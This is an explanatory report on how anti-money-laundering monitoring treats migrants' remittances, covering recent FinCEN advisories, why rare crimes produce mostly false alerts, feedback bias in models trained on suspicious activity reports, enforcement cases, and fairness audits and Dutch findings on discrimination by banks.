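The advisory mainly targets payroll fraud by employers. In a typical scheme, an employer hires a labour broker, who sets up a shell company (one with no real business). The employer writes cheques to the shell company for work such as drywall or painting. The broker cashes the cheques, keeps 4 to 10 percent, and pays the workers with cash, cheques or payment apps. Nobody withholds payroll taxes. The broker may also buy a small workers' compensation policy and let employers with hundreds of workers use it as proof of insurance.

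In FinCEN's main example, two Honduran nationals and their associates cashed about $89 million in cheques from construction subcontractors between 2015 and 2022. The scheme cost the United States more than $38 million. In April 2026, a court sentenced the two nationals to 204 and 51 months in prison. FinCEN also says that financial institutions reported more than $2.5 billion in suspicious activity linked to such schemes in 2025. The advisory doesn't give the amount that investigators later confirmed.

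Most of the 18 red flags fit this fraud well, such as companies that pay too little payroll tax for their size and new companies that receive repeated cheques from a large contractor. The remittance flag describes a worker, and it can apply without a shell company, a contractor's cheque or missing tax. A worker whom a broker pays off the books might have such an account, but so might a self-employed cleaner who uses her ITIN as intended, to declare her income and pay tax, or somebody who has received a work permit since opening the account.

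As safeguards, the agencies tell banks that no single red flag is conclusive, that banks should consider a customer's history and other circumstances, and that customers of the same type do not all carry the same risk. They also state that the red flags create no new legal duties. However, the advisory does not describe sending wages home as ordinary or lawful, whereas a FinCEN alert from the previous November acknowledged that the "vast majority" of remittances from the United States are legitimate (FinCEN, 2025).

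In the November alert, FinCEN told money services businesses, which include money transfer operators, that their duty to report suspicious transactions of at least $2,000 covers transfers abroad of money from unlawful employment. It also asked them to mark such reports with a special code. Analysts quoted in the trade press article *FinCEN Targets Undocumented Migrants in Latest Advisory* thought this appeared to contradict earlier guidance and could expose migrants to detention or deportation.

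The FinCEN alert also affects what counts as a false positive. If a woman without a work permit sends her wages to her children and the software flags her, an investigator looking for drug money would call the flag a false positive. But under FinCEN's reading, the wages themselves can justify a report if the transfers reach $2,000. A bank usually can't tell from her payments whether she has a work permit, so it may rely on rough substitutes such as her occupation and the type of identification number she used to open the account.

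In the June advisory, the agencies encourage banks to consider whether an ITIN is a relevant risk factor when they build a customer's profile. A bank that decides it is could raise the cleaner's risk score before she has sent any money. The remittance flag would also be easy to program, because it needs only her occupation, the type of tax number she uses and the share of her payments that go abroad. The circumstances that might explain her behaviour are much harder to put into a rule, so she would depend on an analyst to consider them.

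### Why rare crimes produce so many false alerts

Monitoring, like name screening, produces mostly false alerts because real cases are rare. The usual measure is precision, the share of alerts that are correct:

precision = criminal transfers flagged ÷ all transfers flagged

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 transfers are criminal and a rule catches 80 of them. If it also flags 2 percent of the 999,900 lawful transfers, it produces 19,998 false alerts. Precision is 80 ÷ 20,078, or 0.4 percent, so analysts review about 250 alerts for each criminal transfer they find.

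Now suppose that all the lawful transfers are family remittances, and that the rule flags 6 percent of them because they often resemble the red flags. The table compares these cases with two others. The rule catches 80 percent of criminal transfers in every row.

| Criminal transfers per million | Share of lawful transfers flagged | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 19,998 | 0.40% |
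| 100 | 6% | 59,994 | 0.13% |
| 300 | 6% | 59,982 | 0.40% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 19,800 | 29% |

The rule recognises crime equally well in the first and last rows, but its precision is much higher in the last because crime is a hundred times more common there. The third row shows that if family transfers are flagged three times as often as other payments, they would have to be criminal three times as often for an alert on them to be as useful.

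These figures are not estimates of crime in remittances, but they show why even a small alert rate can matter to a regular sender. If each transfer had an independent chance of an alert, a person who sends money ten times a year would have an 18 percent chance of at least one alert at the 2 percent rate and a 46 percent chance at 6 percent. In practice, a rule tends to flag the same habits again, so fewer people would get alerts, but some would get them repeatedly.

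The same problem appears in a Norwegian insurer's records. Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026), in *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, trained models to find claims that the insurer had refused and reported for suspected laundering. There were 148 of these from 2020 to 2025, compared with about 2.5 million claims that nobody had investigated. The best model ranked nearly two thirds of the reported cases among the most suspicious 2 to 6 percent of claims, which is far better than chance. But reviewing 4 percent of 2.5 million claims would mean checking 100,000, or roughly 1,000 for each reported case found.

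### What the models learn from past reports

A model can learn to recognise crime only if its training data identifies which past payments were criminal, and banks rarely know. The FFIEC tells bank managers to focus on reporting suspicious activity rather than establishing whether it was laundering. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) notes that banks get little feedback on their reports, and *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) found that they rarely know the outcome.

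Developers use suspicion as the label when they train these models. Goldar and colleagues write that models typically learn to predict suspicious activity reports because cases confirmed in court are too rare. Östman and colleagues add that these reports often contain unverified or subjective suspicions. In an older Australian project, *Towards Artificial Intelligence Enabled Financial Crime Detection* (2021), experts identified suspicious transactions from their own experience. They couldn't label all 100,000 transactions by hand, so the researchers also used automatic methods.

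The Norwegian study shows how weak such labels can be. Public court records contained no laundering prosecution from any of the 148 reported cases. The customers weren't necessarily innocent, but the model received the same label for cases with very different evidence. In one, a car's electronic identity matched a vehicle reported stolen. In another, the investigator suspected that a customer had bought goods with undeclared income but decided it wasn't necessary to ask for bank statements.

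The best model was trained on every claim that investigators had found suspicious, including 1,800 that they closed for lack of evidence. It outperformed a model trained only on the reported laundering cases, which found about 53 percent of those cases. This may be because fraud and laundering share features, as Goldar and colleagues suggest. But their test measured how well the models predicted the insurer's own decisions, so a model that reproduced an investigator's habitual mistakes would also have scored well.

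Experience does not necessarily correct those habits. Goldar and colleagues cite Ogbeide and colleagues (2023), who compared risk assessments with court outcomes and found that experienced AML professionals did no better than novices.

Uneven scrutiny makes the problem worse. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of customers who send money to Portugal and to Somalia, and both groups behave the same way. After an official warning about Somalia, the bank reviews 6,000 of the Somalia customers and only 2,000 of the Portugal customers. If analysts find 5 percent of the reviewed customers in each group suspicious, they file 300 reports on the Somalia group and 100 on the Portugal group.

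A model trained on these reports would rate sending money to Somalia as three times as risky. If the bank then divides the next year's 8,000 reviews in proportion to the scores, it will again review 6,000 customers who send money to Somalia and 2,000 in the comparison group. It will file 300 and 100 reports on them, as before, which will appear to confirm the model. If the bank reviews only the customers with the highest scores, the gap will grow. The training data will also label any launderer whom nobody reviewed as a lawful customer.

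Some parts of this loop are well documented. Banks and insurers train models on reports and get little feedback. Goldar and colleagues also warn that changes in staffing, pressure from regulators and investigators' focus can alter which cases get labels. They reduced the number of lawful claims from quieter periods so that their models wouldn't mistake the date of a claim for a sign of crime. However, none of this evidence comes from a money transfer operator's records, so the claim that the loop operates against people who send remittances is an inference from how the models work.

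In August 2023 FinCEN asked financial institutions to look for payroll fraud in construction, and it has since observed a "significant amount" of reporting on such schemes. A count of reports can't show whether the fraud increased or institutions found more of it because they were looking. The June 2026 advisory asks banks to add a code to their reports on unauthorised work, and a bank could easily use that code as a training label. Its model would then learn which ITIN holders analysts had found suspicious, whether or not any of them had taken part in payroll fraud.

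A bank could test for uneven scrutiny by reviewing customers chosen at random rather than by score. In the example above, analysts would find 5 percent of each group suspicious. The bank still wouldn't know how many of those customers were launderers, because the analysts would again be recording only suspicion.

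## How much crime passes through remittances, and how much does screening find?

Nobody has measured what share of remittances is criminal. But court records show that serious crime passes through small transfers, and that firms with weak checks have let it continue for years.

### Westpac and Western Union

In October 2020 the Federal Court of Australia ordered Westpac, one of the country's largest banks, to pay A$1.3 billion for breaches of AML law that the bank had admitted (*Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre*, 2020). According to the judgment, Westpac failed to look properly into 262 customers whose payments matched known signs of paying for child abuse material. Three of them already had convictions for child exploitation, and police arrested one of them again after the case began. The court didn't find that the other 259 had committed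 a crime, but it found that Westpac could have reported some customers years earlier with proper monitoring. It attributed A$300 million of the penalty to this failure.

Westpac also failed to report 19.5 million international transfers on time. Australian banks must report every such transfer, suspicious or not. The late and incomplete reports covered just over A$11 billion, or roughly A$560 per transfer, about the size of an ordinary remittance. But the transfers varied widely in size. AUSTRAC (2019), the Australian agency that brought the case, described payment channels that carried many small sums but could also take single payments of up to A$100 million. The judge said that low-value payments are not always low-risk, which is a reason for caution about exempting remittances from checks because they are small.

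The American case against Western Union was mainly about fraud. In 2017 the company agreed to forfeit $586 million and admitted that between 2004 and 2012 it had processed hundreds of thousands of transactions for agents and others involved in an international fraud (Justice Department, *Western Union Admits Anti-Money Laundering and Consumer Fraud Violations, Forfeits $586 Million*). The fraudsters contacted people in the United States and got them to send money by posing as relatives in need or promising prizes or jobs. Some Western Union agents took a share of the money. Software would have had trouble telling a payment to a supposed relative from a remittance, since the sender believed she was helping her family.

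The clearest evidence was in customers' complaints. In 2004 Western Union's security department proposed guidelines that would in effect have suspended any agent who paid out 15 transfers reported as fraudulent within 120 days. The company didn't adopt them. If it had, they would have led to action against more than 2,000 agents by 2012. Western Union also let some American agents help customers split up transactions to avoid reporting requirements, and paid those agents bonuses.

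A federal prosecutor said that much of the money in structured transfers to China came from people who had entered the United States illegally and were paying their smugglers. A money transfer agent in Los Angeles pleaded guilty to structuring. An FBI official said that the agent's company had sent more than $310 million to China in five years, half of it illegally structured and sent with false identification.

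No court convicted Western Union itself, because prosecutors agreed to defer the charges if it reformed. The company also settled a parallel complaint from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, so the claims in that complaint remained allegations. But between 2001 and 2017 prosecutors won convictions against 29 owners or employees of Western Union agents.

Western Union was handling more than 200 million consumer transfers a year by 2012, so the transactions in the admitted scheme were probably well under one in a thousand. That is a minimum for the share of transfers that were criminal, because it leaves out crime that nobody noticed. The useful signals in both cases were quite specific. At Westpac they were payments that fitted a particular crime, and at Western Union they were complaints about particular agents. Neither case shows that broader rules, such as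 flagging all transfers to a certain destination or from several senders to one recipient, would have caught the offenders.

### The Minnesota order

The latest American measures are based more on suspicion. Since February 2026, banks and money transmitters in the two counties that include Minneapolis and St. Paul have had to report when local senders transfer $3,000 or more abroad. In August, FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements on Certain Financial Institutions* (2026) extended the requirement until February 6, 2027.

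For each transfer, the firm must report the recipient's name, address, date of birth, phone number and email address, and whether any of the money came from a government contract or benefit programme. For a hawala ledger entry, the operator must also state whether it uses cash couriers to settle the debt. Firms may rely on what the sender tells them unless they have reason to doubt it. Davis Polk's *FinCEN actions in Minnesota reflect shifting approach to enforcement* (2026) notes that firms don't normally ask whether money came from benefits.

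The threshold is about eight to ten times a typical remittance, so most family transfers fall below it, though money collected for a funeral might not. An earlier order for parts of the southwest border set a $200 threshold, which FinCEN raised to $1,000 after lawsuits in Texas and California.

The government's reason for the Minnesota order is benefit fraud. The Treasury Department (2026) says that "extensive schemes" diverted money meant for people who lack housing, are short of food or have disabilities. Newsroom America's *Bessent Unveils Minnesota Fraud Crackdown as FBI Arrests Four in $41 Million* (2026) reports two of the criminal cases. The claims have very different standing:

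| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Salim Said, a restaurant owner, took part in a $49 million fraud on a child nutrition programme | Conviction on 21 counts; sentence of 30 years |
| Four people tried to obtain more than $41 million through Medicaid fraud and caused losses of $21.65 million | Indictment and arrests |
| Four money services businesses in Minnesota may have broken AML law | FinCEN investigation |
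| Fraud has cost Minnesota "potentially billions of dollars" | Treasury statement |
| Fraudsters laundered "a portion" of this abroad | Treasury statement, with no amount |

Said's conviction proves a large fraud took place, but it doesn't show how much of the money left the country or whether any of it went through a money transfer operator. Treasury's announcement of the renewal also gives no count of the cases that the first six months of reports helped open.

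The order applies to senders of every origin, although Treasury used the phrase "Somali Fraud in Minneapolis" in the title of a January press release. In an alert that month, FinCEN listed large wire transfers to people or companies abroad as one of its red flags for the nutrition fraud, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A Somali family in Minneapolis that sends unusually large sums home could match that red flag even if it had received no benefits.

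### The $8 billion alert

On October 30, 2026, FinCEN issued a national alert about transfers that agents abroad direct through American money services businesses. The alert cited more than $8 billion in potentially suspicious wires that financial institutions reported for 2021 to 2025.

In the typical arrangement, a commercial agent abroad tells an American money transfer company to pay another foreign business, which the agent describes as a supplier or partner. IANS's *US warns of risks in overseas money transfers* (2026) explains that the bank handling the payment may know little about the agent, the recipient or the deal behind it. Criminals could use this to hide who ends up with the money. Much older FinCEN guidance already required money services businesses to vet and monitor their foreign agents.

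A cleaner who sends $200 to her father is not making this kind of payment, but her operator might make one when it settles. Suppose the American operator owes $50,000 to a hawala broker in East Africa who has paid out remittances. The broker might ask the operator to pay a Dubai wholesaler that supplies his goods. That payment would match the pattern even if every transfer behind it was lawful, and the operator's bank would see only that it paid the wholesaler.

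The $8 billion is a total of potentially suspicious activity. EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (2026) reports that it can include failed attempts, lawful activity, money coming into the United States, and running totals from several reports on the same customer. FinCEN's alert doesn't give the number of separate payments. It discusses entities with links to terrorist financing but doesn't say how much of the total involves them.

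This sum, about $1.6 billion a year, mostly covers payments between businesses and may count some of them more than once. Dividing it by the $72 billion in remittances that FinCEN gives for 2024 therefore does not show that 2 percent of remittances are suspicious. In the alert, FinCEN warns banks against assuming that all money services businesses carry the same risk, and notes that these firms help people whom banks serve poorly.

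### What authorities do with reports

The best-known American figures on the use of suspicious activity reports come from the Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby, which surveyed 19 large banks in 2018. In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. At that rate, about 16 alerts in 10,000 would have led to an inquiry that the bank knew of. Europol, the EU police agency, found in 2017 that European authorities investigated about 10 percent of reports further.

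Banks have an interest in showing that reporting is wasteful, and the 4 percent figure probably understates use, since investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that 72 percent of personnel at six federal law enforcement agencies had used reports filed under AML law, including routine reports on large cash transactions, in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. Both findings can be true, because most investigators can find the database useful even if they never look at most of what is in it.

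A report can also be useful only when combined with others. *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports, noting nearly $13 billion* (Greig, 2026) describes FinCEN's analysis of more than 33,000 reports on cryptocurrency investment scams from about 1,300 institutions. Each institution usually saw only one stage of a scam, but together the reports covered about $12.7 billion in thefts. Many of those reports may never have led to a call to the bank that filed them.

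None of these figures is specific to money transfer operators. The Western Union case suggests that counting their reports would reveal little, because the company's reports almost never identified suspicious activity by its agents. Authorities also use reports to check the firms that file them. In December 2025, according to McGuireWoods, FinCEN began examining filings from more than 100 money services businesses near the southwest border for signs that the businesses themselves had broken the rules. The Treasury Department has called the reports prompted by its advisories "highly useful", but did not say what share of them investigators used.

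### Official risk ratings

FATF asks each country to assess its own risks. Its guidance divides risk into threat (who wants to launder money, and how much), vulnerability (how easily they could use a given sector) and consequences. Because consequences are hard to estimate, the guidance allows countries to concentrate on the other two. Britain's 2020 national assessment rated money service businesses high risk for both money laundering and terrorist financing.

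Assessors usually base such ratings on criminal cases, suspicious activity reports and the judgement of police and supervisors. They give weight to features that remittance firms can't easily change, such as cash, fast payment abroad, large networks of agents and customers who may use a firm only once. A high rating therefore means that a criminal could use the sector fairly easily. It doesn't measure how many customers are criminals. A sector could deserve a high rating even if only one transfer in 100,000 was criminal.

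Because assessors draw on suspicious activity reports, the ratings can also reflect the uneven scrutiny that affects models trained on those reports. According to FinCEN's November 2025 alert, the risk of money services businesses varies with the number and volume of their transfers and the places they serve. A bank that applies a national rating to every operator ignores these differences.

### When is an alert wasteful?

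An operator can count its false alerts, but not the launderers it missed or deterred. Suppose that 1,000 criminal transfers a month pass through an operator, and that better checks deter 900 of them. The software then raises 5,000 alerts and finds five of the remaining 100. This looks like a poor result, because 99.9 percent of the alerts are false and 95 percent of the remaining criminal transfers are missed. But an operator that started with 100 criminal transfers and deterred none could have the same figures. And if the 900 transfers moved to a competitor or an unregistered broker, the checks reduced crime at the first operator but not overall.

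Firms and supervisors therefore tend to count what they can see, such as alerts reviewed and reports filed. A filed report counts as output even if no one ever reads it. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that American supervisors have proposed to judge banks on "significant or systemic" failures rather than technical ones. This change could weaken the incentive to file reports just in case, but supervisors still would not know how much crime the remaining reports uncover.

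The value of an alert depends on the seriousness of the crime it might help uncover, as well as on how often alerts are wrong. In the earlier example of a rule that flagged 6 percent of lawful family transfers, analysts reviewed about 750 alerts for each criminal transfer they found. If each review takes $20 of an analyst's time and costs the family $10 in delay and phone calls (both invented figures), finding one criminal transfer costs about $22,500. That is a small amount to spend on stopping someone who pays for child abuse, but a large amount to spend on discovering $300 in undeclared wages. If the authorities act on only one in ten of the criminal transfers found, the cost per case acted on rises to $225,000.

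The fact that nearly all remittance alerts are false does not by itself make them wasteful. A better test is whether a firm could switch off a rule and still find the same cases. An operator that serves only Somalia could probably switch off a destination flag without missing any, because the flag matches every customer. A rule built around the payment patterns in the Westpac case might be worth keeping, even with hundreds of false alerts for each offender. The test also needs to count the harm to customers, and $10 would be far too low a figure for a family whose account was closed after an alert.

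## What have audits found about unequal treatment by origin?

No public audit appears to have measured how often a live screening system wrongly stops remittance senders of different origins. Researchers have tested methods for such an audit on simulated payments, and Dutch authorities have studied complaints, customers' experiences and banks' procedures. The Dutch evidence includes rulings that a bank discriminated against customers during its checks, but it doesn't show how often software makes mistakes about each group.

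### What an audit would measure

The basic measure is the false positive rate, the share of lawful transfers that the software flags:

false positive rate = lawful transfers flagged ÷ all lawful transfers

An auditor calculates the share of lawful transfers flagged in each group and compares the results. Suppose a bank's software flags 6 percent of lawful transfers by Somali customers and 2 percent of those by Portuguese customers. The Somali customers' transfers trigger false alerts three times as often, but the gap is only 4 percentage points, or 0.04. *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues, 2024) treats gaps above 0.05 as significant, a cut-off taken from earlier research, so this gap would fall below it. The paper also divides the gap by the higher of the two rates, because all the rates tend to be low when crime is rare. That gives 0.67,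 which is far above the cut-off.

Such a gap has many possible causes. The Somali customers might pay in cash more often, or have newer accounts. An auditor can narrow down the causes with a paired test, which submits two cases that are identical except for a name or a nationality. If only one raises an alert, that detail made the difference. However, a paired test can miss a rule that flags cash transfers to Somalia, because the rule would treat both cases alike, even though it would mostly affect Somalis at a real bank.

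Causal analysis covers both possibilities by splitting the gap in two. Let F(origin, behaviour) be the share of transfers the model flags when the auditor sets the customers' origin and gives them the payment behaviour typical of some origin. Then:

total effect = F(Somali, Somali) − F(Portuguese, Portuguese)

direct effect = F(Somali, Portuguese) − F(Portuguese, Portuguese)

indirect effect = F(Somali, Somali) − F(Somali, Portuguese)

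Suppose the model flags 2 percent of transfers by Portuguese customers. If the auditor relabels those customers as Somali without changing their behaviour, it flags 5 percent. If their behaviour changes as well, it flags 6 percent. The total effect is 4 percentage points, of which 3 come directly from the label and 1 comes indirectly through behaviour.

A simpler measure is the flip rate. The auditor resets everyone's origin to one reference group, adjusts their behaviour to match, and counts the decisions that change:

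flip rate = transfers whose result changes ÷ all transfers tested

If the software flags 600 of 10,000 transfers by Somali customers, and treating those customers as Portuguese removes 450 flags and adds 50, then 500 decisions change and the flip rate is 5 percent. This rate measures how much the software's decisions depend on origin, but it doesn't show which group is treated worse.

### Three models and a simulated economy

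Lea Multerer and colleagues, from the Swiss research institute IDSIA and the bank UBS, applied these measures in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*. To their knowledge, this is the first AML study to separate direct from indirect effects.

They used a dataset that IBM had simulated, with 5,078,345 transactions over 18 days and about 515,000 accounts. About 0.1 percent of the transactions were laundering. The data didn't include countries, so the researchers assigned one to each account from the name of its bank. If the name gave no clue, they used the currency in which the bank most often sent money. They also gave each account a behaviour score, which rises with the number and total value of its payments:

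behaviour = log(number of payments + 1) + log(value in thousands of dollars + 1)

Country explained about 9 percent of the variation in this score.

The researchers then trained three models, with and without the country and behaviour data. XGBoost combines many small decision trees and reads each payment as a row in a table. The other two, GIN and PNA, are graph neural networks, which also learn from the web of payments between accounts. The researchers judged accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with recall, the share of laundering that the model catches:

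F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The audit measured fairness by comparing 21 sending countries with the United States. The effects below are percentage changes from how often each model flags payments when every sender is American, so +50% means 1.5 times as many flags.

| Model | F1 without the added data | F1 with it | Median total effect of country | Range of direct effects |
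|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.15 | 0.19 | +49% | −53% to +43% |
| GIN | 0.20 | 0.42 | −22% | −79% to +590% |
| PNA | 0.56 | 0.58 | −6% | −14% to +46% |

The GIN model gained the most from the added data and also had by far the largest direct effects. The largest came from changing the sender's country from the United States to Saudi Arabia, which raised the number of flags by 590 percent with behaviour held fixed. The model had partly learned a real difference in its data, because 0.45 percent of payments from Saudi accounts in this simulated economy were laundering, compared with 0.10 percent of those from American accounts. But France had the same laundering rate as the United States, and changing the sender's country to France still raised the number of flags by 171 percent.

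PNA, the most accurate model, gained little from the extra data and relied on country much less. Multerer and colleagues describe its effects as close to zero, which is fair compared with GIN, though a 46 percent increase for Belgium would matter to a real customer. None of this shows in the flip rates, which were between 0.14 and 0.21 percent for all three models because the models flag very few payments and about 45 percent of the payments already came from American accounts.

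XGBoost raised about 50% more flags for a typical country than for the United States, and nearly all of the difference was indirect, meaning that it arose through behaviour. Multerer and colleagues regard an indirect effect as possibly acceptable, since the behaviour may be a legitimate sign of risk. But much of what makes remittances look suspicious is behaviour, such as frequent small cash payments. Auditors who accepted every indirect effect would therefore accept most of the false alerts that migrants get for supporting their families.

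The researchers see a trade-off between accuracy and fairness in these results, but the evidence is thin because they tested only three models on one dataset. The models also received the country and behaviour data together, so GIN's improvement can't be attributed to country alone. And the most accurate model was among the fairest, which suggests that a bank with better information about how money moves might have less need to consider a customer's country.

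The test shows that the method can find a model's dependence on country and separate it from the effect of behaviour, and other researchers can repeat the test because the data are artificial. The results are not evidence about real Saudi or French customers, because the researchers attached the country labels to simulated accounts, and a different simulation could have put the extra laundering elsewhere.

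A bank would have to adapt the method before using it on remittances, because the test changed the country of the sending account. A Somali man in Minneapolis who sends money from an American account would be counted as American. The auditor would need to change his nationality or the transfer's destination instead.

### Earlier tests

Multerer and colleagues cite two earlier studies that measured gaps between groups without separating their causes. Kamalaruban and colleagues, some of whom work for the fraud detection company Featurespace, compared how card fraud models treat men and women. They trained the models on two sets of simulated card payments and allowed five false alarms for every fraud caught. At that setting, the models protected men and women from fraud about equally well, but false positive rates for the two groups differed significantly in relative terms.

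The gaps remained after the models were retrained without gender, probably because other details in the data were correlated with it. The destinations of a customer's transfers can similarly reveal nationality.

In the other study, *Explainable and fair anti money laundering models using a reproducible SHAP framework*, Mazumder (2026) trained two money laundering detection models on 10,000 artificial records and compared results by age and by stand-ins for region. The models caught a larger share of suspicious cases in some groups than in others. Setting different alert thresholds for different groups reduced the gaps. But this comparison covers only suspicious cases, so lawful customers in one region could still face more false alarms than those in another.

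### What happened at Dutch banks

The most complete evidence from real banks comes from the Netherlands. Two large banks, ING and ABN AMRO, paid hundreds of millions of euros in 2018 and 2021 to settle cases over weak anti-money-laundering controls. Banks then checked customers much more heavily, and their reports of unusual transactions rose from almost 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024, according to *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (2026), a report by the Algemene Rekenkamer, the national audit office.

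Three ING customers complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In July 2024 it ruled that ING had discriminated against two of them by blocking and checking payments because of names that didn't sound Dutch. The third case was still pending, according to the Institute's *ING discriminates against two customers by blocking and verifying payments* (2024). It also found that ING had carelessly handled a discrimination complaint. The Institute's rulings don't bind banks, but Dutch courts must take them into account.

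*Sanctiecontroles* (Van Praag, 2024), a legal scholar's commentary whose title describes sanctions checks as a cure worse than the disease, explains how such cases arise. Names like Klaas Bakker and Piet Jansen aren't on the sanctions list, but someone who sends money to a man called Abramovich may have to wait while the bank checks whether he is the listed one. So a bank can apply the same procedure to everyone and still delay mainly the payments of people with foreign names.

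Surveys suggest that many more people feel they have been treated unfairly. In a study for the finance ministry, KPMG (2024) interviewed and surveyed members of the public about discrimination in their dealings with banks or payment firms. About one in ten said they had or might have experienced it, compared with about one in three people with a non-Western migration background. Excessive checking was the most common reason.

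When the ministry repeated the survey in 2025, 4.9 percent reported discrimination, down from 6.5 percent in 2024 (both figures exclude people who weren't sure). Among people with a non-European migration background, the share fell from 14 to 9 percent. Among everyone who reported discrimination, 45 percent named their age as a reason.

These perceptions could overstate or understate unequal treatment. A customer who has to explain a cash deposit can't see whether the bank asks other people the same questions. Another may never learn that software gave her a high risk score because of her nationality.

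One interviewee's story in the KPMG study comes close to a paired test. The interviewee said that several migrant churches had been advised to put native Dutch people on their boards to get around a bank's policy. One organisation did so, on paper only, and could then open an account. If nothing else about the application changed, the origin of the board members made the difference. But this is a single story, and KPMG's quotation doesn't include the bank's side.

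The audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, found a similar pattern among religious institutions, one of three groups whose experiences it studied in 2024 and 2025. Migrant churches and mosques had much more trouble with bank checks than Catholic and Protestant churches did. This matters for remittances because migrants often pool money through their congregations. Most owners of bars, restaurants and hotels, by contrast, reported no serious consequences, although many of them also handle cash. The audit office concluded that there were signs of discrimination. It did not examine the banks themselves and could not establish how many reports banks had filed on these groups or how many involved laundering.

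The most reassuring finding comes from the Dutch banking association, which asked its members to assess their own customer checks and found little or no structural discrimination (NVB, 2024). This is weak evidence because the banks were assessing themselves. Half of the participating banks had received discrimination complaints about customer checks in the previous year, and all of them acknowledged that they might be missing some signs of discrimination.

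ING later took a different view of its record, writing in a letter to customers that the discrimination they experienced was mainly linked to ethnic background or nationality, and that most of it occurred during legally required checks such as those against money laundering (ING, 2025). The bank placed much of the blame on how it had carried out the law. Among other things, it apologised for overlooking customs such as the use of cash during religious holidays. It did not say how many customers this had affected.

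The Dutch central bank (DNB) has since surveyed 26 banks and 13 payment firms about what they are doing to address discrimination, for its report *Discriminatie Bewust Tegengaan* (2025). Most of the banks had assessed the risk of discrimination in their AML and sanctions checks, but slightly under half had not yet acted on the results. Half of the banks had also considered whether their choice of which risks to accept might discriminate, but some of these wrongly assumed that excluding a customer under AML law could never be discriminatory.

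DNB also criticised how banks looked for unequal treatment. Many assumed the risk was higher in processes that relied more on human judgement, but DNB pointed out that algorithms can be biased too. A bank that checks only the decisions its staff make could miss a threshold or risk score that disadvantages one group.

The latest official review is *Tegengaan van discriminatie door banken* (2026), by the AFM, the Dutch conduct regulator. The AFM asked five banks to rate their own efforts against discrimination, then checked their answers against documents and visited their offices. It found that the banks had made improvements. It also said discrimination is hard to detect, because the people affected rarely complain and there are few objective measures. The review gives no false positive rates by origin or counts of account closures by nationality.

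The two rulings are strong evidence that one bank's checks discriminated against particular people. The surveys and the audit office's findings make it unlikely that these were isolated cases. But they don't show how much of the extra checking began with software rather than staff, and they can't show whether the groups that banks checked most had done more to justify checks.

### Is country a fair sign of risk?

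Banks that use country in their risk scores are doing what regulators encourage. Some countries have weak controls, and sanctions apply to particular places. A bank may also find it much harder to verify a recipient or the source of a customer's money in some countries than in others. A bank that ignored country altogether could miss risks it has a legal duty to consider.

Kifid, a Dutch complaints body, accepted this kind of reasoning in *Uitspraak Geschillencommissie Financiële Dienstverlening nr. 2022-0346* (2022). Rabobank had refused to open current accounts for a woman and her children because of her connection with Panama, which counted as a high-risk country. She argued that this was discrimination by nationality and that the bank had to give her a basic account. Kifid rejected her claim, holding that the bank had adequately explained why it couldn't meet the requirements of AML law.

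The objection to country-based rules is that country is closely tied to ethnicity, so a rule about Somalia can affect mostly Somalis without mentioning them. Under European law, an apparently neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is a suitable and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

Multerer and colleagues are more willing to accept indirect effects than direct ones, but an indirect effect in the statistical sense may well be indirect discrimination in law. For example, a rule that flags frequent cash transfers abroad does not use nationality, so a causal analysis would find no direct effect. A court could still ask whether the rule catches enough crime to justify the burden on migrants, and whether a narrower rule would be enough.

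Both approaches therefore depend on whether the flagged behaviour is a sign of crime, and whether country helps predict crime once the bank knows how a customer behaves. To find out, a bank would have to compare confirmed crime among customers who behave alike but have ties to different countries. The audit office mainly criticised the Dutch system for imposing heavy checks on some groups without anyone knowing whether they pose a greater risk. Until someone knows, it is partly guesswork to claim either that country is a useful warning sign or that it is merely a stand-in for ethnicity.

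It also matters whether the software uses the transfer's destination or the sender's nationality. The destination is a much better guide to risk, since the money will end up there whatever passport the sender holds. If a Somali citizen pays his landlord in Rotterdam, the bank learns almost nothing about the payment from his passport. Even a good reason for extra checks doesn't automatically justify refusing service. DNB notes that Dutch AML law doesn't require banks to exclude whole categories of customers, and it considers such exclusions undesirable.

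### Why published studies leave out error rates by group

Recent papers on detecting laundering report how much crime their models find and how many alerts they raise, but not which customers are falsely flagged. One reason, as with name screening, is that researchers seldom have real data. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, note that rules also restrict disclosure of what happens to reports of suspicious transactions. They used 9.5 million simulated transactions. On the test portion, their best single model raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct. Eight false alerts are too few to compare groups, and because the customers were simulated, a comparison would reveal little about real Rwandans.

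*Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes a money mule model in live use at the Singaporean bank OCBC. Over four weeks in December 2025, analysts reviewed 400 customers whom the model had selected and confirmed 89 percent as mules. That leaves about 44 false alerts, which would be too few to reveal anything but a very large difference between nationalities.

The OCBC paper lists the details that most influenced the model's risk scores. Age came first, with older customers getting higher scores, and country of domicile was not in the top 15. This is mildly encouraging, but the list is based on averages across 400 customers. If 1 percent of them lived in a particular country, living there could greatly raise their scores while hardly changing the average.

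Banks also often lack the data they would need to compare ethnic groups. Kamalaruban and colleagues explain that privacy concerns and regulation limit access to it. As a workaround, they mention estimating a person's ethnicity from surname and address, but any errors in those estimates would carry over into the audit.

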